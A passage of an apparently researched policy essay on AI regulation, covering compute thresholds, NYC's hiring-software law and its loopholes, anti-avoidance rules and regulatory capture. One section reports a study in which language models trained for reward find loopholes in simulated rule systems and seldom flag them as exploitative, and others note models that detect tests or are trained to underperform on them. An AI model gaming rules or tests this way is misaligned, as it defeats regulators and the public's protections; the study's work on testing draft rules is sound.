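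*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. Yet estimates that Heim and Koessler cite suggest that fine-tuning and other changes after the main training run can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. They nevertheless advised regulators to count only the main run, because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and would have to keep recalculating the total. The states' broader count has held up better, because developers have put much more effort into reinforcement learning after the main run since 2024.

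The largest omission is inference, the computation a model uses when it answers a question. A user can use more of it by asking for many answers and keeping the best. Suppose a model solves a hard problem one time in ten and the user can recognise a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^n, which is 65% for 10 attempts and 96% for 30, with no extra training. Models can also use more inference by working through a problem at length before answering.

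*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that enough inference compute could make a model below a threshold as powerful as those above it. The paper expresses doubt that anyone given a GPT-4-level model and 100,000 times the usual inference compute could make good use of most of it without substantial further research. But it also reproduces a chart from ARC Prize that shows scores on the organization's reasoning test for AI systems rising without a plateau as computation increased 10,000-fold.

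Adding inference compute to the threshold would be awkward. A model's training compute is fixed once training ends, but its inference compute depends on who uses it and how intensively, so the same model could be above and below the threshold on the same day. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares existing threshold laws, found none that attaches a duty to inference.

These papers mostly explain how the link between compute and capability could weaken, but there is at least one prominent case where it did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the company's earlier and generally weaker GPT-4.5. This is a single reversal between neighbouring models from the same company, and it does not show that a model trained with a thousandth of the compute could have matched either.

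Thresholds also catch more models than lawmakers had in mind. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10^26. One reason is that computation is getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $70 million training run of 2024 would cost under $20 million in 2028. On Kaplow's reasoning, a general duty suits these developers because there are so few of them, an argument that weakens as their number grows.

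A regulator should lower a compute threshold as algorithms improve if it wants to keep catching equally capable models, but raise it as computing gets cheaper if it wants to spare small companies and keep its workload manageable. Both changes are happening at once, so a fixed threshold can be too high for the first goal and too low for the second.

### The case for a cheap first filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of this but still defend thresholds. In their account, training compute predicts a model's loss (roughly, how badly it predicts text), loss predicts capabilities, and capabilities predict risk. Each link is imperfect. If each had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected these variables, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and say it should not decide which safeguards a model ultimately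 needs.

They argue that regulators can use training compute to decide which models deserve a closer look. Such a proxy has to be cheap to measure and available early, and outsiders should be able to check it. Training compute does well on all three. Cloud providers, for example, can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model. Regulators in other fields also use crude filters this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether contaminants exceed a set concentration, and studies the site thoroughly only if they do.

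Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, of which 10 are dangerous. A threshold flags 50 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones, so the regulator has 50 models to examine instead of 1,000. Closer testing clears the 42 harmless ones, though their developers lose some time and money. But the regulator never examines the 2 dangerous models below the threshold.

So the filter defence deals well with false alarms, because further scrutiny can correct them, but poorly with misses, which are final unless the law has another way to reach the model. Better algorithms, distillation and inference all produce misses. Europe's power to designate smaller models therefore matters, provided the Commission learns about those models in time. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, but it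 left those models to future legislation. Until then, the law only encourages developers to report serious incidents involving models below the threshold.

Hooker is much harsher and calls current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her evidence includes Falcon, a model with 180 billion parameters that does worse than a version of Llama-3 with 8 billion. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because training compute also depends on the amount of training data, and a small model can make up some of the difference by training on more text. Her stronger objection is that the laws did not say precisely how to count FLOP, which leaves room for manipulation. Heim and Koessler agree that there is no standard method, but think the details matter little when the largest training runs are growing about fourfold each year. That is probably right for most models, but not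 for one just below the threshold.

She instead proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a fixed percentile of the models released each year, together with a risk index that combines several measures. The index would be harder to game than a single number. But with a percentile threshold, a developer could not be sure whether a planned model would be covered until competitors had released theirs. The threshold would also cover the same share of models every year, however dangerous they were.

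### Would capability be a better trigger?

Politicians and companies have also criticised size as a basis for regulation. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) recounts that when Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed a broader AI bill in 2024, he objected that it would apply strict standards based on model size without adequately considering whether the system was used in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed SB 53, which also depends on training compute. The two decisions are easier to reconcile given that SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and report information, so it does less harm when it applies to the wrong model.

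In September 2026 OpenAI urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements. A developer's duties would then depend on what its model can do, which is closer to what the public worries about. OpenAI also has little to lose, since almost any test would cover its models, and a capability rule might also cover competitors that train more cheaply. This is a reason to care about who designs the tests, though not an argument against the proposal.

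Capability tests are also proxies. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's answers, and that failing to find an ability does not prove the model lacks it. A company could choose tests its model does badly on, or train the model to do badly on the tests the law uses.

Ordinary mistakes can also make a test unreliable. Suppose a law covers any model that scores at least 95 on a 100-question virology test, and the answer key is wrong on 8 questions. A model that answers every question correctly would score 92, so the law would not cover it.

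Test questions also end up on the internet and in training data, and a model may then score highly because it remembers the answers rather than because it can work them out. A law that applied to models with high scores on such a test would cover some harmless ones. The consequences are worse if the test measures safety, because a developer can train a model to refuse the exact requests in the test while it still answers similar ones. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

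Timing is also a difficulty. A rule that requires a developer to protect a model from theft during training needs a trigger that works before training starts, when nobody can test the model and forecasts of its abilities are unreliable.

The two triggers already work in sequence. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety frameworks that require stronger safeguards for models with certain capabilities. SB 53 requires large developers to set such capability thresholds. Compute and revenue determine which companies must do so, and those companies then write the capability tests themselves.

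### Compute, capability, revenue and use

Heim and Koessler rated possible triggers by how closely they track risk. The table gives their ratings for compute, capability tests, users and applications. They did not rate revenue, which is not directly connected to what a model can do.

| Trigger | Link with risk | When a regulator can know it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | Before training | Efficient or distilled models, and heavy inference |
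| Capability tests | Medium to high | During or after training | Abilities the testers fail to bring out |
| Revenue | Weak | Before training, from last year's accounts | Well-funded start-ups with few sales |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | Mostly after release | Stolen models, and a single dangerous user |
| Application | High for some risks, low for others | Sometimes before release | Uses the developer did not plan for |

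Unlike the other proxies, revenue indicates who can afford to comply. A company with $500 million in sales can pay people to write a safety framework, while a university laboratory perhaps cannot. Revenue is a reasonable basis for deciding how much paperwork to require, but it makes little sense for deciding whose models might help someone build a weapon. New York's original spending test was better for that purpose because it at least tracked the size of a developer's training runs.

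Some harms depend mostly on where and how a system is used. A hiring tool can treat applicants unfairly whether its training took 10^20 FLOP or 10^26, and a compute threshold would miss almost all such tools. The EU regulates them by application instead. It also counts users where harm grows with reach. Its Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model with 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market.

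Newsom's objection is therefore strong for hiring, credit and medicine, but weaker for catastrophic risks, some of which arise before a model has any users. A thief could copy a model during training, or the developer could lose control of one that it uses only internally. In either case, a rule that applies only once a model is put to a high-risk use would come too late. Compute is a flawed proxy, but it is one of the few things a regulator can check that early.

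## How do firms and AI systems obey a rule and defeat its purpose?

An employer may be able to avoid New York City's Local Law 144 without changing its software, whereas a developer that trims a training run to stay under a compute threshold has to accept a slightly weaker model. The law took effect in July 2023 and applies to automated employment decision tools, meaning software that scores, ranks or classifies people for hiring or promotion. An employer that uses one must tell applicants about it and post a summary of an independent bias audit online each year. Applicants can ask for a person to review them instead, but the employer can usually refuse.

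*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) attributes much of the law's trouble to how it defines a tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, counts software as a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a manager's.

Two employers might lease the same software. The first gives the software's score 40% of the weight, with 30% each for the interview and past experience, so the law applies. The second gives the score 33%, experience 33% and the interview 34%, so the law doesn't apply as long as the score can't overrule the other two factors. The second employer's applicants may lose jobs because of the software nearly as often, but nobody has to audit it or tell them about it. The weights are also the employer's own description of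 how its managers decide, which outsiders can't check.

The employment law firm Fisher Phillips tells employers in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* that they can properly say the law does not cover them if human managers play the predominant role. If managers read every application and often disagree with the software's score, the software decides less than it did, which some of the law's supporters presumably wanted. But if managers glance at the score and approve it, applicants have lost their protection, and the paperwork may look the same in both cases.

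### Why a missing notice does not prove a violation

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched employers' websites as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had posted both.

The students found nothing on the websites of about 95% of the employers, which could have several explanations. An employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may have sent its notices by email, which the law allows, or put the audit on a page that the students missed. Less innocently, it may never have heard of the law, or may have an audit that it prefers to hide. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot tell whether the employer has complied.

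Nobody can calculate the compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered. If it covered only 20, 18 audits would mean 90% compliance. If it covered 300, they would mean 6%. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using AI hiring tools for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* describes other employers that also backed away from them.

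Employers also have good reason to withhold a bad result. The fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. Publishing a selection ratio below the four-fifths threshold could help the plaintiff in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more. The published audits look suspiciously good, with only 9 of 386 ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, possibly most, fell below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with low ratios before the Cornell search began and did not reply when the researchers asked about it. This is what one would expect to see if employers were hiding bad audits, but it does not prove that they are.

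In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched until November 2024 and found 116 audits, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. They found that readers can learn little about bias even from a published audit, partly because many applicants' sex or race is missing from the data. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.8. But if another 50 applicants didn't report their sex, and all of them were women and only 5 advanced, the true rate for women is 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio drops to 0.6.

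The choice of measure can also hide bias. For software that gives scores, auditors report the share of each group that scores above the median. Even if the same share of men and women score above the median, an employer that interviews only the top 5% could still interview mostly men. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that an audit can leave out particular periods of past data, provided it discloses the omission.

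The department did little to find out what employers were not disclosing. The state Comptroller's auditors examined its enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that they called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's complaint handling and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article by a technology vendor, reports that, according to the audit, the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17. It also reports that the department received two complaints in two years, and that only 3 of the auditors' 12 test calls reached the right place.

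There were only two complaints, but applicants who don't know about the software can't complain or sue. According to the Comptroller's statement, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing.

Enforcement has since become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a more aggressive commissioner, more money and a new research division. More investigators can catch an employer that hides an audit or misreports its weights, but they can't do much about one that actually gives the interview a 34% weight, because that employer has broken no rule.

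The obvious fix is to widen the definition. Wright and colleagues would cover any system that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, whatever the employer says it does with the result. Draft rules in Illinois would require notice whenever AI is used to "influence or facilitate" an employment decision, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Either wording would cover the employer with the 34% interview, but also companies whose managers barely look at the score. Those companies would then have a new reason to argue about what "influence" means.

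### Training an AI system inside a rule system

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether AI systems would find loopholes in rules without being asked to. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems in which a language model earns points for outcomes such as cheap travel or high sales. Thirty-two are historical, based on real rules whose loopholes had come to light. The researchers removed the later amendments from these rules and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 are synthetic, with loopholes that the researchers planted in made-up but realistic rules. The last 20 are fictional versions of the synthetic ones, set in invented worlds.

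In each round of training, the model reads the rules, the scoring system and any patches so far, and then writes a batch of plans in ordinary language. A second AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, acts as the simulator. It matches each plan to actions on a fixed list that the first model can't see, works out their consequences and gives the plan a score. A plan that violates a patch earns nothing. Any other valid plan earns

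reward = e + q

Here e is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it does not. q is the plan's rank within its batch, from 0 to 1. A plan that sets a record and ranks first in its batch earns 2. Training makes plans with above-average rewards more likely. The system then writes a patch for every successful loophole and adds it to the rules, so the model has to find another way to score in the next round.

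The researchers compared this with three search methods that used the same model and number of attempts but no training. Best-of-N writes all its plans at once. Iterative prompting shows the model the growing list of patches. EvoPrompt repeatedly combines and alters earlier attempts. In the table, recall is the share of the answer key that a method found, and precision is the share of its loopholes that matched the key.

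| Method | Historical recall | Historical precision | Synthetic recall | Fictional recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| EvoPrompt | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Training | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Training clearly did best on the historical rules, but not on the two invented sets. EvoPrompt roughly matched it on the synthetic rules, and both EvoPrompt and best-of-N beat it on the fictional ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that persistence helps less with the invented rules, because each rule's weakness is concentrated in a planted loophole. They also found that a model trained on the historical rules scored over 15 points higher on the invented sets than models trained on those sets directly, although that figure comes from the best of several saved versions.

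The historical result also needs caution because its loopholes are public knowledge, and the model had probably read about some of them before the experiment. Without any training it could already find 54% of the answer key, so training added about 7.5 percentage points to the best of the simpler methods. Repeating the experiment with four other models gave recall between 46% and 52%. The evidence that language models can produce loopholes when they are only trying to score well is therefore stronger than the evidence that training makes them much better at it.

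A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, produced these scores by simulating the outcomes and judging whether each loophole matched the answer key. The researchers compared 100 of its matching decisions with human labels and found agreement on 93, which is respectable given that the two human annotators agreed with each other on only 83. People also accepted about 90% of its translations of plans into actions. These checks make it unlikely that the judge's errors explain the result, but they don't show that a plan would work against a real agency. Liu and colleagues claim only to have found a mechanism.

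### Why heavier penalties did so little

The researchers multiplied the penalties for bad outcomes in the scoring system by factors from 0 to 20. Higher penalties delayed the model's first successful loophole but hardly changed how many it eventually found. That makes sense if a good loophole seldom triggers a penalty, because increasing a penalty has no effect when it isn't applied.

Changes to the training did not help much either. On three of the historical rule systems, the model found 70% of the answer key on average after ordinary training. The most effective defence made the model's plans less varied and lowered this to 57%.

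When the researchers asked the model to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% as exploitative. It was better at spotting plans with obvious legal or ethical language than plans that exploited an ambiguous procedure or the way two institutions' rules fitted together. Refusals didn't prevent these plans either, because models almost never refused to write plans that scored well, though they often refused direct requests for loopholes.

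This makes a company's internal AI review a weak safeguard for regulators to rely on. A firm could ask its software for the most profitable lawful plan, get one that uses a loophole, and approve it after the review finds nothing wrong, all without anyone deciding to exploit the rules.

### Thirty-month stays

American rules on generic drugs show the same process among people. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 gave generic drug makers a quicker route to approval. If the maker of the original drug sued over a patent, the Act put that approval on hold for up to 30 months. The hold was meant to give a court time to settle the dispute, but some companies sued over further patents and got further holds. Each hold complied with the Act, but together they kept cheaper drugs off the market.

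In 2003, nineteen years after the original Act, Congress limited holds to one per generic application. Original makers also settled their lawsuits by paying generic companies to delay their launches. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that competition law could apply to such payments. Bills introduced in 2025 would restrict other tactics, including "product hopping", in which a company moves patients to a slightly different version of a drug before generics arrive. Congress had not passed the bills when Liu and colleagues wrote.

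The researchers gave their model a version of the rules without these reforms. The first patch it prompted ended the repeated holds, as Congress had done in 2003. The next patches dealt with payments for delay, and later ones resembled the unpassed bills. The match is impressive, but it is a single case that the researchers chose, and they describe the order as a tendency rather than a guarantee. The model may also have learned the history from its training text, including the proposals that never became law.

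Memory is a weaker explanation for the results after the researchers extended this run from 10 rounds to 100. The run accumulated 64 loopholes and 58 patches. The later plans scored lower but often kept the same mechanism, reworded to satisfy the patches. Many patches had blocked one way of describing a trick without removing the incentive to use it. An amendment to a real statute can fail for the same reason. For example, a law that forbids a second hold does not prevent a payment that achieves the same delay.

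### Rules against avoidance

Tax authorities have long dealt with this problem. In 1928 an American taxpayer, Evelyn Gregory, created a company, moved some shares into it and dissolved it six days later to pay a lower rate of tax on the shares. The steps met the statute's definition of a corporate reorganisation. The Supreme Court ruled against her in 1935 because the company had no business purpose and the transaction was not the kind of reorganisation Congress intended.

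Many countries have since written the idea into law as a general anti-avoidance rule. Since 2013 British tax authorities have been able to cancel the benefit of an arrangement if nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action. They must first ask an independent panel for its opinion. Under a 2010 American statute, the test is whether a transaction meaningfully changed the taxpayer's economic position apart from the tax saved, and whether the taxpayer had a substantial purpose other than saving tax.

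A similar rule for hiring software might require the city to disregard any change in the weights that an employer made mainly to escape an audit. Heavier fines alone don't affect a plan that breaks no rule, but an anti-avoidance rule makes the plan itself a breach that can be fined.

The city would then have to work out why the employer changed the weights. Emails between managers and lawyers might show why. If software proposed the change, there may be no such emails, because the managers asked only for the cheapest lawful way to hire. A rule for AI-made plans therefore has to depend more on what the arrangement achieves, as the first half of the American test does, than on what anyone was thinking.

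The size of the penalty creates another difficulty. Say that avoiding the audit is worth $100,000 to an employer, and that the city has a 30% chance of catching it. If an employer that is caught merely has to do the audit after all, avoidance still gains it $70,000 on average. A penalty of about $233,000 removes the gain, because

0.7 × $100,000 = 0.3 × $233,000 (approximately)

But the city will also make mistakes. An honest employer whose managers really do decide, and who faces a 10% chance of a wrongful penalty, expects to lose about $23,000. It might commission an audit that the law doesn't require of it, or drop harmless software. The penalty that deters the first employer therefore also imposes a cost on the honest one, and a vaguer rule raises that cost because it makes mistakes more likely.

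### What a purpose clause can settle

A purpose clause is a milder remedy. It states near the start of a law what the law is for, and courts can use it to choose between two readings of an unclear provision. It takes almost no effort to write, and it gives judges some protection from the accusation that they invented the purpose.

Judging compliance by a law's purpose is difficult because legislators rarely have just one. The European Union's AI Act begins with several aims: promoting trustworthy AI, protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and supporting innovation. A regulator and a company could each cite these aims to support opposing readings. New York City's law would raise the same problem. The employer that gives the software's score a 33% weight should be covered if the law's purpose is to tell applicants when software affects their chances, but that employer has done what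 the city wanted if the purpose is to keep people in charge of hiring.

Courts are also reluctant to let a general statement of purpose override clear words, especially when a fine is at stake. The definition of "substantially assist" may be awkward, but it is clear, since 34% is more than 33%. A purpose clause would probably not change that result unless the city also allowed courts to set the definition aside, which would be an anti-avoidance rule.

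The same New York department is already involved in a dispute over this tradeoff between flexibility and certainty in consumer law. WilmerHale explains that the department can't challenge a business practice as "unconscionable" until it has made a specific rule, which takes a long time. A bill introduced on 12 November 2026 would let it act directly against practices that, for example, take unfair advantage of a consumer's lack of knowledge. The department could then respond immediately to a new tactic, but a company might learn that its practice was unlawful only when it received a complaint.

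People are entitled to know what the law forbids before it punishes them. Developers also need some idea of what regulators will accept when they decide whether to build a product or hire a safety team. If they can't predict this, cautious firms hold back while bold ones carry on, roughly the opposite of what a safety law should encourage. Tax authorities ease the problem by ruling on some transactions in advance. An AI regulator could do the same if its staff understood the systems well enough.

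### Testing a rule before it becomes law

Liu and colleagues suggest using their method to test draft rules. Drafters would describe who the law covers, what those people can do and what they gain from it. They would train a model to score well under the draft, have lawyers examine its plans, rewrite the provisions that failed and repeat the process. Earlier studies had already prompted models to look for loopholes, including in tax law, so a committee without the money for training could prompt a model instead. It might not lose much by doing so, given how well best-of-N did.

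A major advantage is that all of this happens before anyone has to obey the law. Firms can still tell from the final text what they may do, and no court has to decide afterwards that they should have known better. New York could have found its problem with the 34% interview this way and changed the definition before employers built hiring procedures around it.

Testing is still less dependable than the 61% figure suggests, because that figure covers only loopholes people had already discovered. A new law has no list of known loopholes to compare against, so nobody can say what share of them a test has found or how many of its results are wrong. Liu and colleagues describe the output as hypotheses that experts must check, and their drug-patent run alone would have produced 64. Each repair also makes the law longer and can create new gaps where it meets an older provision. The simulation can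 find only problems that its designers' assumptions about the world allow.

A list of loopholes also helps people who want to exploit them. Liu and colleagues withheld the detailed plans that could work against current rules. A legislature that debates in public would find it harder to withhold such plans, and companies could run their own tests the day a bill appeared, perhaps with better models and certainly with more to gain. Since it is no longer possible to keep the method from companies, legislatures have reason to test early and fix the loopholes they find.

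Testing should come first because it creates the least uncertainty for firms. An anti-avoidance rule makes more sense as a backstop for what the tests miss. It is better suited to laws covering the few companies that train the most advanced models, because they have lawyers, can ask for rulings in advance and could do great harm through a single loophole. The thousands of New York employers that lease hiring software would find a definition based on what the software does easier to follow than a rule about their motives.

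## How can legislatures keep regulators and standards bodies to the purpose of the law?

An anti-avoidance rule gives officials more discretion, and the legislature then depends on them to use it for the law's purpose. Officials may have their own aims, or come to share those of the firms they oversee. Political scientists have a simple model of when a legislature should take that risk.

Suppose a legislature cares about how strict AI testing turns out to be in practice, and places its ideal at zero on a scale. Results above zero are too strict and results below it are too lax. The result depends partly on the policy and partly on conditions that nobody knows yet, such as how capable next year's models will be:

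result = policy + conditions

Conditions average zero, and their standard deviation, σ, measures how uncertain the legislature is about them. The legislature's loss is the squared distance between the result and zero, so one large miss adds more loss than two misses half its size.

A legislature that fixes the policy in advance does best by setting it at zero, which gives an average loss of σ². If it instead delegates to an agency that sees the conditions before acting, the agency can offset them and get exactly the result it wants. If that result is a distance b from the legislature's ideal (the agency's bias), the legislature loses b², so it should delegate when b² is smaller than σ².

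If σ is 3 and b is 2, fixing the policy produces a loss of 9 and delegating produces a loss of 4. If companies then spend several years hiring the agency's staff and supplying most of its information, and b rises to 4, the loss from delegating rises to 16. The legislature would then do better with a crude rule written in advance, even though the agency still understands the technology better than any legislator does.

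The agency in this model sees conditions perfectly, which no AI regulator can. If the regulator's best estimate has an error variance of v, the expected loss from delegation is b² + v. With a b of 2 and a v of 6, the loss is 10, slightly more than under the fixed rule, so a loyal regulator without enough engineers may do worse than the rule. The regulator can ask the companies for help, which lowers v but may raise b.

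AI probably makes both sides of the comparison large. Fast-changing technology raises σ, which favours delegation. But *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rapid innovation, concentrated resources and an information gap between industry and regulators also make capture more likely, because officials who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant technology companies for it.

### Keeping an agency close to its purpose

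Appointments act most directly on b. A legislature that can reject nominees can refuse one whose aims differ from its own, but it votes at the start of the job and the nominee may change later. A budget cut punishes an agency that has strayed, but it also weakens the agency's good work, and losing engineers raises v.

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) that legislators can use procedures to control an agency even when they do not know which policy is best. An American agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, answer the important ones and give reasons that a court can review. It therefore can't surprise Congress with a finished policy. The people who stand to lose find out and complain to their representatives while there is still time to change the rule.

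Legislators can also use procedure to favour the groups they meant the law to help. For example, two AI laws could state the same purpose, but one could require a developer to prove that its model is safe while the other requires the agency to prove that the model is dangerous. Many more models would reach the market under the second law.

Procedures take time, and well-funded companies can use them more than anyone else. Suppose consultation brings b back from 4 to 2, but the delay adds a loss of 3 for the legislature. The total loss from delegation is then 4 + 3 = 7, still less than the fixed rule's 9. If the delay adds 6 instead, the total is 10 and the fixed rule is better.

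The legislature also has to find out what the agency is doing. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), McCubbins and Schwartz compared two ways to do this. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators or their auditors routinely inspect a sample of the agency's work. In "fire alarm" oversight, legislators give citizens and interest groups the means to complain or sue, and step in when somebody does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly preferred fire alarms, which take little of legislators' time and effort and direct them to the problems voters care about. They were responding to scholars who had seen few police patrols and concluded that Congress neglected oversight.

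Oversight that relies on complaints fails in the same cases as lawsuits, when victims don't know that software was involved or the harm is too large to undo. The extent of what New York City had missed under its hiring law became clear only when the state Comptroller's auditors checked. AI regulation therefore needs more routine inspection than McCubbins and Schwartz's reasoning would suggest for most fields, by inspectors who understand the models.

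### How companies influence AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as industry influence on policymakers that results in policy against the public interest. By this definition, lobbying that leads to a good rule is not capture, and neither is a bad rule that officials came up with on their own.

The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They spoke to congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of ways in which companies influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Two researchers then independently sorted the answers into categories. These are the six channels that came up most often:

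| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What it can look like |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies argue that regulation would cost America a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists meet officials privately or invite them to dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund laboratories that also need their computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Developers withhold details of their training data |
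| Status | 7 | Politicians adopt the views of admired executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence the press, which influences policymakers |

Agenda-setting is hard to guard against because much of it looks like help. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics. The company may be right about each detail while nobody asks whether the product should be on sale.

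The economist George Stigler's classic theory of capture predicts that established firms will seek heavy regulation to keep out competitors. Most of the interviewees feared weak regulation or none at all, and only three discussed competition. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) agrees that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out rivals, but uses this to argue against a central AI regulator. AI threatens the incomes of schools, doctors, lawyers and media companies, and they could press the regulator to be too strict. In the delegation model, the legislature loses b² whether the regulator is too strict or too lenient.

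Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against assuming that they had. The counts measure which channels experts considered important, not how much any channel changed a rule, and the experts had seen a list that may have prompted their answers. A later study, described in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, found 27 established patterns of corporate capture in news coverage of major AI events. It uses much more material than the 17 interviews, but covers only influence that journalists noticed.

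A recent European case shows why capture is hard to prove. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, chair of Siemens' supervisory board, as its unpaid envoy for industrial AI. Siemens had lobbied to exempt products covered by the EU's machinery rules from the AI Act, and Antena 3's *Scandal la Comisia Europeană* reports that legislators agreed to this in summer 2026. UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates appointment of Siemens chair as AI envoy* reports that the Ombudsman is investigating how the Commission handled the possible conflict of interest. That inquiry can't establish whether the exemption harms the public, or whether legislators would have passed it without Siemens' lobbying.

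Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government, independent funding for research, stronger ethics and transparency rules, and better access for civil society groups. Technical expertise looks the most valuable of these, because it lowers v without making the agency more dependent on the companies.

### Did the AI institutes drift?

An agency can also move away from its original purpose because politicians told it to. Political scientists distinguish bureaucratic drift, in which the agency itself strays, from coalitional drift, in which new politicians win power and want something else. Horn and Shepsle pointed out in 1989 that protecting against one can increase exposure to the other, since an agency that closely obeys current politicians will also obey their successors.

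Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the UK's AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A minister changed the institute's mission publicly, so this was not a case of the institute drifting from its purpose. He did not override Parliament either, because no statute had ever set the institute's mission.

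In the American case, too, the elected principal had new aims and the agent followed them. The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center would still test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but its new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The Republican platform of 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, so voters had some notice of the change.

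Trump announced a third body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026, using "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the Force, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) among its other leaders. They have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which would make the report due around 1 February 2027. The Force answers to the president and his chief of staff, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, and its duties under its charter include recommending ways to strengthen the federal response to AI incidents under existing powers.

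The Force is too new to have drifted, and drift would be hard to recognise because its stated aims are to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect the interests of all Americans, with no indication of which comes first when they conflict. Clayton suggested that staying ahead comes first when he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". According to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), he was passing on the president's own priority, so again the agent appears loyal.

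It is less clear that Congress shares the president's priority, as it was still considering a bill on the most advanced AI in October. The Senate confirmed Clayton as intelligence chief in July, before the Force existed. Legislators still have some influence over the Force's work, because it relies on laws that Congress has already passed. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Force is considering how existing liability law might apply to AI companies, and that the FTC is separately investigating several of them.

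A statute would have made all three bodies harder to redirect. Trump could order officials to write "super intelligence" in their letters, for example, but his order does not cover statutory documents, and the legal definition of artificial intelligence remains until Congress amends it. A statute would also have stopped a newly elected government from changing an institute's work as it had promised voters, so a legislature should reserve this protection for purposes that it wants to outlast an election.

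### How a European legal duty becomes a technical standard

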